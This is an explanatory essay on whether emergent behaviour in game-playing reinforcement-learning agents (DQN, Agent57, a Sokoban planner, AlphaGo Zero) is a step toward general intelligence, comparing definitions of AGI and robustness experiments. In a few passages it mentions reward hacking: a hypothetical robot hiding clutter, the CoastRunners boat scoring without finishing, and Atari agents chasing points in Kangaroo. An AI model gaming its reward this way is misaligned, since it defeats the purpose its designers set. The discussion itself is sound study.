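# Emergent behaviour in game-playing reinforcement learning agents, and whether it is a step toward general intelligence

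## How agents learn games by trial and error, and what is meant by general intelligence

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number that indicates how good its situation is, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher numbers. Researchers have long tested RL mainly on games. Since 2013, RL agents have learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, beaten top professionals at Go, and used boxes and ramps as tools in simulated hide-and-seek, which nobody had programmed them to do. Some researchers regard such results as steps toward general intelligence, while others see them as impressive but narrow skills. Judging between these views requires knowing how the agents learn and having a definition of general intelligence precise enough to test.

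### Observation, action and reward

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe a game simple enough to follow by hand. An agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide and can rest or climb on each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but on the next turn the agent slides back down whatever it does. If a rest is worth 1 point, a slide is worth 16. In the original game the agent receives only its reward, but here we assume it also observes whether it is at the bottom or the top. The game then has every part of the RL loop. The environment sends an observation ("bottom") and a reward, the agent sends back an action ("climb"), the environment returns a new observation ("top") and a new reward (0), and the cycle repeats. Legg and Hutter point out that seemingly any game, puzzle or test fits this framework, because it doesn't specify how the agent and the environment work inside.

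RL trains the agent to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and the discount, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. An agent that always rests collects 1 point every turn, so its return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). An agent that always climbs collects 0, 16, 0, 16, …, so its return is 16γ/(1 − γ²). With γ at 0.5, the returns are 2 for resting and about 10.7 for climbing, so climbing is better. With γ at 0.05, they are about 1.05 and 0.80, and the best course is to always stay at the bottom. The two returns are equal when γ = 1/15.

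The discount factor γ determines how far ahead it is worth planning. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and little more than 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. Legg and Hutter give the effective horizon of such an agent as 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps here. They note that a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into actions. For the slide, the policy can be a two-line table, with "climb" for the bottom and "any action" for the top. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose numbers change during training. Some methods train the network to estimate the return that will follow each action, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust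 the policy directly, so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. In both cases, people write the learning procedure and choose the reward, and training produces the policy.

An agent that has only ever rested has no data about the slide. To get some, it has to explore, which means trying actions that don't look best on the evidence so far. The simplest learner in Legg and Hutter's paper keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. Exploring can leave an agent with less total reward for a long time. In an example from the paper, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another experiments for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up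 only at turn 640. When the first reward comes after a long chain of correct actions, as with a diamond in Minecraft, an agent acting at random may hardly ever reach it.

In games for two or more players, the agent also needs opponents. In self-play, these are copies or earlier versions of the agent, so they start out as weak as it is and get stronger as it improves. Every game also supplies experience from both sides of the board. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of the developers of the Go program AlphaGo, says that the agent keeps trying new strategies, adopts whatever works against its current self, and builds each of these "micro discoveries" on the last, millions of times.

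### What counts as emergent

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that an agent develops in pursuing its reward, and that its designers neither programmed nor directly rewarded. This excludes moves that a programmer wrote in as rules, moves that the agent copied from records of human play, and moves for which the designers gave a bonus reward. If a program first learns from human games and then continues by self-play, only behaviour that departs from those games can count as emergent.

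The older chess programs also fall outside the definition, although their play could look inventive. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and RL, Plaat (2026) recalls learning as a student that computers could never do anything new because they are deterministic, and then finding in game programs "behavior that appeared not to have been programmed into them". Those programs searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same architecture. It calculated its moves and was not trained by reward.

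A behaviour can be emergent without being surprising, since surprise depends on the observer. Even climbing the slide is emergent under this definition, because the climb itself earns no reward. The cases that attract attention are those where a long chain of steps links the reward to the behaviour and nobody foresaw the result. Emergent behaviour can also be unwanted. Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 anecdotes of AI systems surprising their makers, give the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might learn to hide things in the wrong cupboards. That would be both emergent and a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

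### Why researchers chose games

Games have a built-in measure of success, such as points or a win. They also run on computers, often much faster than real time and in thousands of copies at once, and the agent's mistakes don't break any equipment. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. Nobody could gather that much experience with a robot in a kitchen. Chollet argues that this abundance of experience weakens the case for treating skill at games as evidence of intelligence. Popular games also have rankings and professional players, so a program's results can easily be compared with human performance.

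Researchers also chose games for their reputation. In the 1970s many people thought that chess required the whole range of rational human thought, and that a machine would need that whole range to master it. After Deep Blue's victory, Plaat writes, attention moved to Go, where programs had played no better than strong amateurs for years and experts thought a champion program was at least a decade away.

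### Language models and harnesses

Many recent game-playing agents are built on a pretrained language model, a network that first learned to predict large amounts of text, mostly from the internet. Its developers then usually trained it further with RL, for instance on mathematics and programming. Such a model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. To play a game it needs a harness, which is software that passes it the observations, keeps its notes from one turn to the next, and turns its written answer into a button press or a move. The network itself usually stays fixed during play, so anything it learns about the game has to be kept in the text it is given. Its training text may include guides to the same game, which makes it hard to tell whether the model worked something out or learned it from a guide. A good harness can also raise the score of a model that has not changed.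 Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, recommend testing the model and its built-in tools together as one system. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### A general method and a general agent

Claims about generality in games conflate general methods with general agents. A general method is a learning procedure that researchers can apply separately to many games, producing a different agent each time. The best-known early example learned dozens of Atari games, but a network trained on one game was of no use in the next. A general agent is a single trained agent that can play many games, including new ones.

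Chollet makes the same distinction more formally. He separates the "intelligent system", which for games is the procedure that builds and trains a network, from the "skill program", the finished network that plays one particular game. On his account, high skill is a property of the finished network, and whether there is any intelligence depends on how the procedure produces that skill.

General agents do not have to learn. From 2005 to 2016, an annual General Game Playing competition gave programs the formal rules of unfamiliar games and had them play immediately. Many entrants relied on search, simulating possible continuations of the game. They could play many games because they received the rules in a form they could compute with, whereas an agent that receives only screen images lacks this advantage.

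### Three definitions of general intelligence

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, and people have since used it for various kinds of highly capable AI. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also contributed to the first of three attempts to make the idea measurable.

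That attempt is universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter started from an informal summary of many older definitions, according to which intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

In words: take every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. For each, work out the total reward V that the agent π can expect to collect there. Multiply this by a weight that shrinks as the environment becomes more complex, and add up the results. The sum is the agent's universal intelligence. There is no discount γ, because Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. (In their own version of the slide game, the rewards halve with every turn, which has the same effect as a γ of 0.5.)

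The weight depends on K, the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The measure favours simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a polynomial that fits the four numbers equally well gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns does well by this measure.

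The measure rewards agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue would earn a lot of reward in chess, which is a single environment with a small weight, and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter conclude that it ranks below their simple learner, which uses a table and acts randomly 10% of the time. Nobody can calculate an exact score because no general procedure can compute K. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore treated the design of a practical test as a separate problem. Any real test can use only a finite sample of environments.

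Chollet's definition shifts the weight from what a system can do to how efficiently it came to be able to do it. Intelligence, for him, is skill-acquisition efficiency over some range of tasks. He gives a full formula in terms of program lengths and also a schematic one, in which each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the result is an average over tasks, weighted by how much one values each of them. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution already present in the system before training starts. Experience is the relevant information that it receives during training, counted only where it is new to the learner. If a quick learner has absorbed what it needs after ten steps of a course and a slow one takes a hundred, the quick one is charged for ten steps and the slow one for all hundred. With skill and difficulty equal, a system that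 needed ten times as much knowledge and experience in total gets a tenth of the credit.

Generalization difficulty measures how much the solution a task requires differs from the shortest solution that would have been perfect in training. In Chollet's example, the task is to label points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true"; the test point is −0.1, and its correct label is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits the training points but mislabels the test point. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly. If the shortest training solution is also good enough for the test, the generalization difficulty is zero, and a system gets no credit for the task however high it scores.

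Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization. Robustness is the ability to handle new cases from a known range within a task. Flexibility is the ability to handle a broad category of related tasks, including situations the makers could not foresee. The highest degree, which he calls generality, is the ability to handle entirely new tasks across the whole scope of human experience. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he defines generality in relation to humans, whose own intelligence he considers broad but specialised.

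The third definition, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), rates systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. The performance levels are Emerging, Competent (the level of the median skilled adult), Expert (at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults), Virtuoso (at least the 99th) and Superhuman (better than all humans). Several game programs rate highly as narrow systems. The paper classes Deep Blue and AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", and it classes the chess program Stockfish and AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go, as "Superhuman Narrow AI". When the paper appeared, it rated no general system as Competent or higher.

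The grid measures performance regardless of the process behind it, so the amount of training plays no part. Morris and colleagues do treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality because, they argue, nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. They did not settle which tasks a general system must master, or how many. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the grid treats generality as all-or-nothing, and proposed five levels of it instead. Burnell and colleagues, among them Morris and Legg, have since partly answered the question of which tasks to include. They name ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose testing each with unpublished tasks that a representative sample of adults also attempts.

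### Four tests for a game-playing agent

Together, the three definitions lead to four questions that experiments can answer, though none of them provides a score for an agent that has just won a game.

A general ability should survive small changes to the game. Legg and Hutter observe that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone altered the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. What Chollet calls robustness is the mildest form of this requirement. Experimenters can test it easily by changing the colours, speeds, layouts or a single rule and having the trained agent play again.

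Whether an agent's behaviour extends to new games matters for general intelligence because Chollet emphasizes flexibility, Legg and Hutter sum performance over environments, and Morris and colleagues require new skills. A test is zero-shot if the agent has had no training on the task. Transfer is a weaker but still informative result, in which the agent performs better on one task, or learns it faster, because of its training on a different one. Chollet adds that the games should also be new to the developers, who may otherwise have built part of the solution into the system.

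Only the test of whether an agent's abilities carry over outside games is relevant to the general side of the grid, where the tasks include language, mathematics and dealing with other people. An agent could pass the test of new games on thousands of them and still be unable to do any of these tasks.

Chollet's measure of intelligence takes into account how much experience an agent needed to learn a game, adding it to the agent's prior knowledge in the denominator. Universal intelligence reflects experience only indirectly, through the reward an agent misses while it is still learning, and the grid of Morris and colleagues leaves it out. For an agent trained from scratch, experience can be counted in games, screen frames or years of play. For a pretrained language model, that count can be very small and still mislead, because Chollet's measure also includes, as prior knowledge, whatever the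 model's pretraining contributes to the game.

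## Atari: one learning method for dozens of games, and the same games slightly changed

DeepMind, in London, developed the deep Q-network (DQN), a learning procedure that mastered dozens of Atari games one at a time. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) tested it on seven games, and a 2015 article in *Nature* extended the results to 49. Few researchers had expected such results; Plaat recalls that most thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games. A network had taught itself backgammon to a superhuman level about twenty years earlier, but similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many people concluded that backgammon was a special case. DQN and its successor Agent57, from 2020, are no longer new, but researchers still use the same games to find out what such agents have learned.

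### From pixels to estimated returns

The Atari 2600 console draws 60 screens a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. DQN converts them to greyscale, shrinks and crops them to 84 by 84 pixels, and feeds the network the last four together, so that the input shows movement as well as position. The network outputs one number for each of the 4 to 18 actions the game allows. Each number, called a Q-value, is an estimate of the return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value and holds it for four frames. In Space Invaders it was three, because with four the blinking lasers became invisible. To explore, the agent acts entirely at random at first, and after a million frames it still makes a random move 10% of the time.

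At the start the estimates are worthless. Training improves them by comparing each one with a slightly better-informed one, made a step later:

target = r + γ × (highest Q-value on the next screen)

Suppose that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the network gives "left" a Q-value of 2. The agent moves left, the ball breaks a brick for 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has a Q-value of 3. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between 2 and 3.7. The higher value for "left" is then used in the targets for the moves that led up to it. Over many updates, a reward raises the values of the actions that made it possible, which may have come hundreds of screens earlier.

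In a method called experience replay, the agent stores each experience (screens, action, reward, next screens) in a memory that holds the most recent million, and each update uses 32 of them picked at random. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, so learning from them in sequence is inefficient. Learning in sequence can also keep the agent stuck in its current behaviour. If the agent mostly moves left, for example, nearly all its new data come from the left side of the screen. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), a post by two of the DeepMind researchers, reports that performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched replay off.

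Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and almost the same settings for all seven games. They also counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training, so that games with large and small scores could share one learning rate. This meant the agent could not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

### Forty-nine games, then fifty-seven

The 2013 agents beat an expert human player at Breakout (168 points to 31), Enduro and Pong. They fell far short at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Seaquest (1,705 to 28,010). Mnih and colleagues attributed this to the need for long-term strategies. Two years later, DQN did better than earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On more than half of the games, it reached over 75% of a professional tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as 0%.

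The best-known behaviour came from Breakout, where DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball went round the back and knocked out bricks from there. This counts as emergent because the game gives points only for breaking bricks. The update rule explains it well enough, since the moves that open the tunnel come shortly before a burst of points, which raises their Q-values.

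The work demonstrated a general learning method, which trained a separate agent for each of the 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis nevertheless called it the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that could handle a wide variety of challenging tasks from raw pixels.

DQN and the systems that followed it still failed at a handful of games, mainly because rewards were rare or came long after the actions that affected them. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before the first reward. In Skiing, the reward arrives only at the end of the run, with five seconds added for every missed gate, so the agent has to work out which of thousands of earlier actions caused the penalty. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) addressed both problems. Its agent receives an extra internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learns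 32 policies at once, ranging from highly exploratory to purely score-seeking, with discounts from 0.99 to 0.9999 (effective horizons of 100 to 10,000 steps). A controller favours whichever policy currently scores highest in the game being played. In Skiing, it quickly settled on a long horizon.

Agent57 was the first such agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard set. Testing every game matters because a high average can hide failures on individual games. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of the game, had a higher average than Agent57, with 27,469% of the human score in Beam Rider, but it played Venture no better than chance and passed the benchmark on only 51 games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, who built Agent57, cautioned that the benchmark may underestimate what people can do and that all existing methods remained far from the best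 possible score in some games. Again, the generality is in the learning method, whose controller they describe as "enabling specialization to the particular game it is learning". Because they rewarded the agent for novelty, its persistence in exploring does not count as emergent, although the routes it found do.

### Changing a game by editing its memory

In all of these results, agents were tested on the same game they trained on, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent could cope if something in the game changed. Earlier researchers had tested agents on harder versions of Atari games, but people also do worse when a game gets harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore made the games easier or changed only their appearance.

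The games' source code is proprietary, so the researchers altered the console's working memory while a game was running. Their tool, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. It can stop the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, or remove the monkeys and coconuts that kill the player in Kangaroo. In Space Invaders, it can shift the protective shields by one pixel, which people often don't notice.

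The main experiment covered 17 games and 32 variations of them. Blüml and colleagues mention 30 variations in their text, but a figure caption gives 32 and the appendix names all 32. They compared six agents that learn from pixels: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), and two that adjust the policy directly (PPO and IMPALA). Several other agents received information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. The pixel agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games and never on the variations. Each then played every version 30 times.

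For comparison, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. The final analysis included 128 of the 160 participants (one passage in the paper gives 134). Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played the variation for another 15. They received £7, plus up to £3 for good scores.

Every type of agent did worse on the variations overall. People did better on 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. The table gives typical scores from Blüml and colleagues before and after the change.

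| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
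| StarGunner: no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

Kangaroo is a special case because the scoring is partly to blame for the agents' failure. The player is a mother trying to reach her joey, but punching monkeys also earns points, and the agents had learned to go after the monkeys. With the monkeys removed, they scored almost nothing, even though the path to the joey was open. Scoring contributed to a similar problem in the racing game CoastRunners, where an agent's boat collected points without finishing the race.

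### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The cause of the failure is clearest in Pong. The computer's paddle always moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above, so its height is a good guide to the height of the ball. An agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. In the original game, this earns the same reward as watching the ball, so training does not favour either method. Researchers call it shortcut learning when an agent relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in training.

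Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong shortcut in 2024. Heat maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible play. Only a change to the game could show whether the agent was relying on the ball or the opponent's paddle. HackAtari's version reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is travelling toward the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height. The ball moves exactly as before and is no harder to hit.

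Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and a random player gets about −20.6 in either version. To compare agents that started from different levels, Blüml and colleagues measured the change in how far each one was above random play, as a share of its original lead:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] ÷ |old score − old random score|

DQN's lead over random play shrank by 86%, from 39.6 points to 5.6, while IMPALA's shrank by 10%. The human players' lead grew by 55%, from 5.4 points to 8.4.

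Freezing the opponent also produces screens that the network has never seen, so a collapse in the score does not by itself prove that an agent was using a shortcut. But unfamiliar screens are not always harmful. When HackAtari coloured all the bricks in Breakout red, DQN and PPO scored slightly higher. The colour of the paddle and ball did matter. In Pong, the shortcut is the best explanation, given the earlier finding that agents also fail when the opponent is hidden.

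### How strong is the comparison with people?

The paper's title goes beyond what its experiments measured. In a footnote, Blüml and colleagues restrict "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task. Even by that definition, several of their results count against the title. IMPALA's average over the 17 games stayed above the benchmark set by professional human testers, although it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. When the cars in Freeway were stopped, PPO's score fell from 31 to 8, but IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. When the flying enemies in StarGunner were motionless, DQN's score roughly quadrupled and IMPALA's grew fivefold.

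It is unclear why IMPALA held up better. Blüml and colleagues point to its larger network and details of its training. But although they describe the PPO agents as using a smaller network in the main text, they describe them as using an IMPALA-style network in the appendix. If the appendix is right, network size cannot be the whole explanation.

The agents that received objects instead of pixels were also less fragile, though some changes still caused failures. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees over a list of objects and their properties, lost only about 20% overall. Colour changes hardly affected agents of this kind. In Boxing, a PPO agent that learned from pixels dropped from 99 points to −1 when its boxer turned red, whereas one that received masks marking the objects scored 96 in both versions. However, when the cars stopped in Freeway, the agent with masks dropped from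 33 points to 0, evidently because it could not adapt to familiar objects behaving differently.

The design of the human study also favoured people in some respects. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to do well. On a sample instruction page, they told participants that all the cars were stopped. Participants always played the changed game last, after about half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. The human players were also weak, which the percentages don't show. In the altered Pong, people scored −12 and DQN −15, a difference within the margin of error, while IMPALA scored 6. These factors don't explain why some agents went from thousands of points to almost none when a game became easier, but they make the size of the gap between people and agents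 uncertain.

A more basic objection is that the human players and the agent did not start with the same knowledge. Kumaran and Hassabis had pointed out in 2015 that people pick up Breakout quickly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall, while DQN had only the pixels, the controls and the score. A person playing Pong has watched objects move for decades and knows that a paddle on the far side does not steer the ball. Nothing in the agent's training could have taught it that. In Chollet's terms, the human players bring a great deal of prior knowledge, and his measure would count it against them.

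The objection is sound as an explanation, and it makes the experiment a poor measure of how well the learning procedures learn. But it does not change what the trained agents can do, and for most of them, skill at Pong did not amount to a grasp of the game. Blüml and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the role of prior knowledge and want designers to build more of it in. Training on varied levels is another possible remedy, though they note that it did not stop agents in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, from learning the wrong thing.

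### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Agents trained from scratch do not always learn shortcuts. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching ahead. Its network has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, and runs three rounds of computation before every move.

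Bush and colleagues first looked for plans in this memory. They trained probes, simple formulas that read the 32 numbers for one square and predict whether the agent will later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board itself, so the network must have worked out the information internally. When the predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and when one turned out to be blocked, the agent replaced it with another.

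The researchers then tested whether the agent acts on these plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and it normally took the short one. They then added to its memory the pattern for "never" on squares along the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. With these changes, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered, compared with about 30% for random patterns of similar strength. Similar changes to the planned route of a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

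Extra time helps the agent too. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five moves at the start, its plans became more accurate and it solved more levels. This benefit appeared at about the same point in training as the plans did. The agent was rewarded only for the puzzle, so the planning is emergent in the full sense. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network of this kind. Parts of its memory store future pushes, and learned connections extend these routes square by square. Where a route meets an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can take over.

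The contrast with Pong may come from training. A Pong agent meets the same opponent in every match, while the Sokoban agent had to solve many different levels, where a cue that works in one layout fails in the next. The network's design probably helps too, since its memory matches the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. They also give examples of the Sokoban agent planning sensibly with extra boxes, or with walls that appear and disappear during play. These individual cases suggest robustness, but without success rates they don't show how common it is.

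### Atari and the four tests

The Atari agents mostly fail when a game is changed slightly, though IMPALA and the object-based agents are partial exceptions. The original DQN experiments included only a mild test of this kind, in which 5% of the agent's moves were random.

The same learning method can train agents to play new games, but an agent trained on one game fails at others. A network that has mastered Ms. Pac-Man loses most of its score even in another maze of the same game.

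Nobody in these studies tested the agents outside games, and there was little to test because the networks could only output joystick movements. Kumaran and Hassabis hoped that the learning method would one day let people ask a Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe, which would have required new training and a new kind of output.

The early results look weakest in how much experience the agents needed, which is also where later work improved most. The 2013 agents trained on 10 million frames per game, about 46 hours of play at normal speed, while the human scores came from people who had played for about two hours. Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play. Its successor, MEME, learned much faster. In Alien, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 scored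 about 3,100 points after 1 billion frames, while MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million, which is still 39 days of continuous play.

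## Go, poker and Diplomacy: strategies people had not found, and a weakness in Go programs

The Atari agents played against game software that never changed its behaviour. In Go, poker and the board game Diplomacy, opponents respond to the agent, and in all three, agents found strategies that experts had overlooked or rejected. The evidence is fullest for Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had started by imitating expert players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

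### How AlphaGo Zero learns

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). A single neural network takes in the board position and the moves that led to it. It outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.

The program does not simply play the move with the highest p. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into the score of every move along the line. At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

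Q + k × P × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Here Q is the move's average score so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and k is a constant. Suppose k is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has P = 0.6, 80 visits and an average score of 0.1, for a total of about 0.17. Move B has P = 0.05, 4 visits and an average score of 0.2, for a total of 0.3, so the next simulation tries B. If B's average stays high, B can end with most of the visits even though the network gave it only a 5% chance. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability in a set called π, which the program uses to choose its move.

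AlphaGo Zero plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 or −1 for the player in question. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term penalises the network when its move probabilities differ from the search's. If the search gives two possible moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the network gives them 0.4 and 0.6, this term is about 0.79. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term, with a very small c, discourages large weights.

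The search usually picks stronger moves than the network alone, so training the network to match the search improves it, and the next search starts from better proposals. Even after training, the program played much better with search, scoring 5,185 on the Elo scale with it and 3,055 without it. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. The program started with more built-in knowledge of its game than the Atari agents had. DeepMind gave it the exact rules, which it needs for its simulations, and built the grid and the symmetries of the board into its design.

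### Move 37 and the corner openings

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone, and players learn to make it only on the third or fourth line. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver recalls that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. He credits the move with winning the game, though this can't be tested. AlphaGo had started from human games, but Move 37 counts as emergent because it departed from what AlphaGo had learned from them.

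AlphaGo Zero provides a cleaner case because it learned strategy entirely from self-play. After three hours of training, it greedily captured stones, as beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of which groups can survive. It also rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries. Silver and colleagues document five common ones. At 47 hours it favoured a corner invasion that professionals also play, but it later switched to a variation that was new to them. Silver says that professionals now study these variations and use them in top competitions.

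The researchers also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human players. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours, which suggests that the self-taught program was playing a different kind of Go as well as a stronger one. AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from human players. Beginners learn about ladders, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in its training.

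### How human play changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, choose its own move in every position and estimate the chance of winning after each choice. The score for the human move is

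decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the professional scores 97. Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and strong Go programs became available in 2017.

To measure novelty, the researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their collection. After AlphaGo, this move came earlier, and its quality improved more than that of other moves. In their regression, which allows for the player and the move number, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and ordinary moves by about 0.60. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than ordinary moves and were still about 0.09 points worse after AlphaGo, so professionals lost much less by leaving known sequences.

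Memorising the programs' moves cannot explain all of the improvement in human play. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although nearly every game has left known sequences by move 21. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. Using KataGo to evaluate players who practise with similar programs is also somewhat circular.

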